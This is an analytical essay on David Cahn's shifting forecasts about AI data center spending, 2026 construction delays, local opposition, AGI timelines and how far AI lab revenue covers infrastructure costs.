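Anthropic's payments would cover the cost of Colossus 1, including the chips, in about six months, before electricity and staff. The payback would take longer with Anthropic's share of Colossus II counted, but it would still be very quick. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the payback for the first two clusters at Colossus II at less than a month, and their cost at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry norm. That cost can't include the chips. Colossus 1 has more than 700 GPUs per megawatt, so $2.7 million per megawatt would be less than $4,000 per GPU,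 while Galileo Research's figures for Colossus imply a price of about $32,000 for each GPU alone.

The xAI case counts against the strong form of Cahn's claim. Building quickly gave xAI a brief lead and a valuable asset, but it didn't keep Grok ahead. However, xAI is only one company, and Cahn's praise of it was conditional on scale being enough.

### Was 2026 the "Year of Delays"?

In December 2025, Cahn predicted that many data centers would fall behind schedule in 2026. He thought TSMC could become a serious constraint, since it had raised its capital spending by only 10% since 2022 while its revenue grew 50%. Generators, cooling units or any of dozens of other parts could arrive late, and there might not be enough skilled workers. If Big Tech companies started putting chips in warehouses instead of data centers, it would be "a telltale sign" that the delays had begun.

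The warehouse test can detect only some of these problems. Chips pile up when a site is missing a generator or a transformer, but buildings sit empty when TSMC makes too few chips. Both kinds of shortage existed in 2026. The main construction surveys count buildings and power, not chips in storage, so they can't show whether Cahn's sign appeared.

They do contain a great deal about delays, including a claim that about half of the data centers due in 2026 have been delayed or canceled. That claim goes back to Wang's outlook of February 24, which covered 777 large projects around the world. Developers had promised at least 16 GW for 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had made no visible progress. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, and 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 had been delayed. Wang concluded that it wouldn't be surprising if 30% to 50% of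 the 2026 capacity was delayed too. A March press release from Sightline Climate (2026) also made clear that the figure was global, and neither document forecast cancellations on that scale.

The claim changed as others repeated it. On April 1 Bloomberg used Sightline's US numbers, 12 GW planned and 5 GW under construction, in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that within days other outlets were reporting that half of data centers were canceled. TechSpot applied the 30% to 50% figure to the United States and changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". In late July Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, presented the February numbers as a recent finding from Currence, Sightline's new name. By October KRDO reported in the headline of *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) that nearly half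 of "all planned projects" were delayed or canceled.

Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, added to the confusion in June by giving a similar number for something else. They wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of all announced US capacity, whatever its opening date, will never get built.

Even under Wang's original forecast, 2026 could set a record. If half of the 16 GW came late, 8 GW would still open on time, a third more than the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted in 2025. The 2025 total was a record, and Wang expected 2026 to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

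Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline started from the wrong list of projects. By their count, just two of the biggest companies had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. They also think that people who compile data sets like Sightline's take press releases too literally. The Cloudburst project in Texas planned to open 50 MW of an eventual 1.2 GW in 2026, but some public estimates counted the entire 1.2 GW for that year. Projects are easy to announce, and by April developers had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW of new demand, almost five times the state's record demand.

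SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has a reason to disparage Sightline's. But the investment bank Jefferies got a similar result, though with much larger totals. The Register reported that in June Jefferies counted 24 GW due to open in the United States in 2026, of which only 12 GW was under construction. Capacity that nobody had started building by June was very unlikely to open by December. Sightline was therefore roughly right about developers' promises, while SemiAnalysis' forecast hardly changed because the firm had never believed many of them.

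Construction was clearly not collapsing in 2026, though a full count of what opened must wait until the year is over. The property firm CBRE recorded a fall in US capacity under construction in late 2025, the first since 2020. In the first half of 2026 it recorded a new high, and vacancy in the main markets fell to 1.4%, according to Vincent (2026) in *CBRE*. Another property firm, JLL, found 66 GW under construction across North America, to open over several years, with tenants committed to 95% of it, according to Data Center Frontier's *Reports*.

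Cahn wrote that in 2026 either much of the new capacity would open, lowering the cost of computing, or projects would start to fall behind schedule. The evidence so far points to both openings and delays. Customers have taken whatever capacity opened, and GPU rents have risen.

Cahn was broadly right that equipment and labor were causes, but money and demand mattered too. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2 GW after disputes over financing and repeated changes to OpenAI's demand forecasts, according to Powerstack, Sightline's newsletter. Winter weather had also damaged the site's liquid cooling and shut down its data centers for a few days.

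### Permits and neighbors

The essays don't discuss the people who live near the data centers. According to Latitude Media, Sightline's February research already listed local opposition as a cause of delay, along with power and equipment.

Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, ran into all of these at once. The project was to generate its own electricity in two gas-fired plants. The permit application for each plant was for just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules begin, but state regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The public submitted about 7,155 comments, and the state ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a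 full review of the route. In June Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

They think such cases are rare, that opposition mostly kills proposals with no equipment on order and no grid connection, and that bans tend to cover places where developers were building little. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Introl reports a larger effect, with 54 local moratoriums blocking or delaying $64 billion of projects, though such a total can include many projects that were never likely to go ahead.

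By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to freeze permits for new data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues see almost no effect on capacity opening in 2026, because any projects in the affected places were at too early a stage. They expect such projects to open in 2028 or later, if at all.

Companies have ways around local opposition. They hold land in several places and often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose. Some spend money locally. Microsoft, for example, put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. But moving to another county won't resolve complaints about the cost of electricity. S&P Global (2026) reported that in April a bipartisan group of governors asked PJM, the largest US grid operator, to help protect customers from data center costs.

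Alternative locations are also getting scarcer. In 2024 Cahn noted that developers short of power in Virginia, Nevada and California were moving to states such as Wyoming, Iowa and Indiana. By April 2026 at least four counties in Indiana had frozen permits for new data centers.

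## How did Cahn's view change between 2024 and 2026?

By the end of 2024, Cahn thought the scramble for land and power was mostly over. In *AI in 2025*, on Sequoia Capital's website, he predicted that capital spending would "begin to stabilize" in the coming year, while companies finished the data centers they had already started. He expected returns on that spending to stay poor.

Cahn wrote that the Big Tech companies were less afraid of losing the cloud business than they had been a year earlier, because they now controlled most of the data centers that run AI and owned large stakes in the leading labs. Spending at Microsoft and Google already seemed to be leveling off in the latest quarterly figures. Amazon and Meta were still increasing theirs, but Cahn thought they might level off in early 2025.

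The forecast failed within a year. By Cahn's count, Big Tech was spending at an annual rate of $229 billion in summer 2024. Fitzgerald's figures imply spending of about $115 billion in the third quarter of 2025, twice that rate. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach expected the four companies to spend $610 billion to $665 billion in 2026, roughly 70% more than in 2025. Microsoft, one of the two companies Cahn thought were leveling off, planned to spend about $190 billion in calendar 2026, an increase of 61%, according to Estrada (2026).

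### Why did rivalry predict both escalation and calm?

Five months earlier, in *Game Theory*, Cahn had argued that rivalry between the same companies kept spending rising. In December he reasoned that because the companies watch each other so closely, all of them would welcome a pause by some, and the industry could settle into a "new equilibrium".

Each prediction holds under different payoffs. In the earlier example with two cloud companies, a company earned 12 by rushing alone and 10 if both waited, so no pause could last. If rushing alone earned only 9, a company would do best to wait when its rival waits, and still do best to rush when its rival rushes. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, both companies could end up waiting or both could end up rushing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

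Cahn argued that the reward might have dropped because a company that already dominates a market gains less from getting further ahead. But his main evidence that the calm had begun was that spending at two companies had recently flattened. He also said little about companies outside the group. By late 2025 he described Oracle and CoreWeave, along with Meta, as going "all in" on data centers. Microsoft and Amazon had pulled back slightly relative to their peers, so he was partly right about two of the four companies for a while.

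In July 2026 Cahn wrote that spending had sped up again that year, and he credited AI agents that can work on long tasks. He was explaining the spending by what the technology can do rather than by the race between its buyers.

### Talent as the new bottleneck

Cahn wrote in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, published on Sequoia Capital's website in June 2025, that people in AI had stopped talking about the size of clusters and started talking about researchers. A year earlier, the cost of computing had been driving labs out of the race and had left five "finalists": Google, Meta, xAI, and the Microsoft-OpenAI and Amazon-Anthropic partnerships. Now new labs, including Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and China's DeepSeek, presented talent as their main advantage. Meta had bought 49% of the data company Scale and brought in its chief executive, Alex Wang, to lead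 a new lab.

Cahn concluded that "large-scale clusters alone are insufficient" and that the next advance would take a scientific breakthrough. Labs were bidding for the few people who might make one. Like sports teams, the labs had very rich backers and offered their stars tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike athletes, AI researchers seldom have long contracts, so a rival can poach them at any time. In TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025), a summary of an interview from the same month, Cahn places the talent race only in "inning two".

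This differed sharply from his suggestion in August 2024 that efficient construction might matter more than research. But Cahn still thought computing mattered. Meta and other labs were limiting their research teams to about 50 people, and according to TBPN Digest, he thought this made sense only if computing gave them a lasting advantage, because ideas leak so easily. The topics listed for his October interview on 20VC, *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025), include why building physical data centers is "a Moat".

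That hedge was sensible, because computing soon became scarce again. Anthropic, which Cahn had singled out in December 2024 for its talent, spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. This turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Researchers and computing were now both bottlenecks. Sequoia also had an interest in the talent argument, because it had invested in Safe Superintelligence.

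Cahn found it ironic that AI labs had ended up in exactly the kind of race that people who work on AI safety had popularized as a danger to avoid. He called the race their "boogeyman" and wrote that it had come about: "First compute and now talent." He didn't discuss whether it makes AI more dangerous.

In 2024, Cahn described companies responding, often reasonably, to what their rivals did. He later blamed the race on human nature, writing that people never decide they have enough of something wonderful. The difference matters for efforts to slow the race. If companies are responding to each other, an agreement or a smaller prize could change their behavior, but neither would help much if people can't stop.

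### Spending that only AGI could justify

Cahn made his most pessimistic argument later in 2025, in a Substack essay titled *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. A deus ex machina is a plot device that suddenly resolves a hopeless situation. The essay is undated, but he discusses GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and he returned to the same theme in December. Cahn wrote that companies were now talking about data centers that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power, and he argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify such an investment. He doesn't define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

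Cahn asked readers to imagine two estimates of the chance of AGI, one implied by companies' spending and the other based on what scientists believe. He thought the first was rising while the second fell. Much larger clusters had brought smaller improvements, GPT-5 seemed to him an incremental step, and leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts.

Cahn even thought the rush might delay AGI. Labs were paying so much that promising scientists left their PhD programs, and once hired, they worked on projects with a horizon of one to three years. Most of the money went into one approach, making language models larger and improving them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If AGI needs a new idea, the people most likely to find it may be working on something else. Cahn also rejected the argument that computing power would be worth stockpiling anyway, since chips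 lose their value too quickly.

A reader replied in the comments that AI could pay for itself without AGI. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year and pays about $55 trillion in wages. If AI agents raised output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year, which the reader thought would justify $1 trillion of annual spending. But by Cahn's method, steady spending of $1 trillion a year on data centers requires $2 trillion of annual revenue, so AI companies would have to collect more than half of the gain. That doesn't strictly require AGI, but it would require a lot of pricing power, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

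Revenue growth since then also weakens Cahn's claim. In the essay, he put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $5 billion. By July 2026 he was citing rumors of $60 billion, and he attributed the improved prospects to coding tools without saying that AGI had arrived.

### AGI later, adoption sooner

In *AI in 2026*, Cahn wrote that the new consensus put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with the researchers Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever. The main risk he saw was that today's data centers would be out of date by then. But he expected AI adoption to speed up. He described startups that had gone from nothing to $100 million in revenue as the story of 2025, and predicted that in 2026 people would start talking about a "$0 to $1B" club.

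He had also changed his mind about which products would matter. A year earlier, he had predicted that AI search would spread in 2025, and had treated the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as a kind of search engine for code. In December 2025 he named coding and ChatGPT as AI's two "killer apps". That judgment was better, and it helps explain why revenue grew so much in 2026.

Some of Cahn's colleagues disagreed with him about AGI. Sequoia Capital's website lists an essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang titled *2026: This is AGI*. According to Beliūnas (2026), in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*, Grady told Boston College's investment committee in September 2026 that Sequoia believes AGI arrived in November 2025. Cahn predicted a delay into the 2030s a month after that date. Grady chose November 2025 because Anthropic's Claude Code and Opus 4.5 had shown that agents could do long, complex work on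 their own.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. An agent that can do a long programming job may meet Grady's definition and still lack abilities such as continuous learning. Cahn saw the lack of such abilities as a reason to expect AGI later. But forecasts from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also conflict with the consensus he described. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, expected it within two to three years. In November Shane Legg, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. People who run AI labs have reason to be optimistic, but by late 2026 Cahn could no longer have said there was a consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s.

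Cahn's emphasis shifted during 2026. In *After Certainty*, he described AI's capabilities as "startlingly good and getting better" and its adoption as "painfully slow and difficult", although it was accelerating, especially in coding. In December he had expected the technology to disappoint and adoption to be rapid. He now warned investors against relying on AGI as a story that explains everything, because it gave them a false sense of certainty. He advised them to work out, for example, which industries coding agents would disrupt, and to accept that they might be wrong.

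### From $840 billion to $1.5 trillion

Cahn kept the revenue calculation through all these changes. In June 2025 he assumed that Nvidia's data center sales would reach a run-rate of $210 billion by the end of the year, which gave $840 billion of required revenue. He added that his 2024 estimates of Big Tech's AI revenue had probably been too high. In July 2026 he calculated the new total in two ways:

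- $375 billion of Nvidia sales × 2 for the rest of the data center × 2 for profit margins = $1.5 trillion
- $750 billion of data center spending by the biggest cloud operators × 2 for profit margins = $1.5 trillion

The two methods agree partly because both use the same doubling for margins, so comparing them tests only whether chips make up half the cost of a data center. That test is rough, because neoclouds also buy Nvidia chips and Google spends part of its budget on its own chips. Goldman Sachs has a similar figure of $765 billion for AI capital spending in 2026, but its model also starts from forecasts of Nvidia's sales. With Dubach's lower range for Big Tech, the second method gives $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

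Cahn's $1.5 trillion figure for 2026 is the revenue needed to justify infrastructure spending about half that size. Fernholz's TechCrunch article, *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, mistakenly gives it as Cahn's figure for the spending itself. The $3 trillion is Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed to justify everything bought since ChatGPT's release in 2022. His four published totals add up to $3.14 trillion, though he notes that a precise sum would use actual sales over each twelve months instead of run-rates.

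Nvidia has already passed the level that Cahn assumed. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about 93%, or $108 billion, came from data centers. That is $431 billion at an annual rate, and multiplying this annual figure by four raises the required revenue to about $1.7 trillion.

### How far has revenue caught up?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's amended filing to go public. OpenAI's was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). At that rate, their combined revenue would be $108 billion a year.

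Dividing Cahn's totals by the equipment's life in years makes them comparable with such figures. If the equipment lasts four years, the revenue it needs each year equals Nvidia's run-rate, because dividing by four cancels the two doublings. The first three rows of the table count only OpenAI's revenue, since Anthropic was much smaller then, and the last two include both companies. OpenAI's part of the July 2026 figure is calculated from the growth rate in The Straits Times.

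| Date | Nvidia run-rate | Required revenue | Lab revenue, annualized | Lab revenue as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion | $3.4 billion | 2% |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | $87 billion | 23% |
| November 2026 | $431 billion | $1.7 trillion | $108 billion | 25% |

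The two labs now bring in about a quarter of the revenue that one year's purchases require, compared with a fiftieth in 2024. But the yearly shortfall has more than doubled in dollars, from about $147 billion to $323 billion. If the equipment from all four years has to earn back its cost at the same time, the shortfall is larger still, and the labs cover only about 13% of the required revenue. These shares leave out AI products from Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies, so the true shares are higher.

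Cahn wrote that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth, and that coding offered a clearer path to paying for data centers than anything had in 2023. Although his firm owns part of Anthropic, the company's growth is real.

Optimists also point out that customers are waiting for the equipment. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz made this case when it launched a fund for AI infrastructure, according to 董's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. Martin Casado, a partner there, contrasted GPUs with the fiber-optic cable laid during the dot-com boom, much of which sat unused. He said manufacturers sell practically every GPU before they make it, and suppliers of key components have orders through 2028. The firm expects the biggest cloud operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But cloud companies and labs place most of those orders, so full order books don't show that the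 final customers will pay enough.

Grady compares AI with the market for services rather than with software alone. $431 billion would be about two-thirds of the software market, which is about $650 billion a year, but only 2% to 4% of the $10 trillion to $20 trillion that customers spend on services each year.

Skeptics can point to the labs' finances. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI is still "far off from profitability". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance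 was nearly 20% below its own projections.

Public investors have also become more selective. In July, Alphabet's shares fell 6% after its free cash flow turned negative, while Microsoft's rose 15% after Azure grew 43% and cash flow stayed positive, ARPU reported. The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag* describes a widening divide between Wall Street and Silicon Valley and reports that market nervousness has delayed several medium-sized stock offerings.

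Timing is the hardest part of the dispute. Fernholz cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, who noted that the Big Tech companies expect their free cash flow to accelerate sharply in 2028. If purchases stay at their current level, AI revenue will eventually have to reach about $1.7 trillion a year, 16 times what the two labs earn now. If the labs' revenue grows as fast as OpenAI's did in the past year, when it nearly tripled, they will reach that level in about two and a half years. If it only doubles each year, they will need four years, and by then the chips bought in 2026 will be close to the end of the lifespan that both Cahn's critics and his supporters assume.
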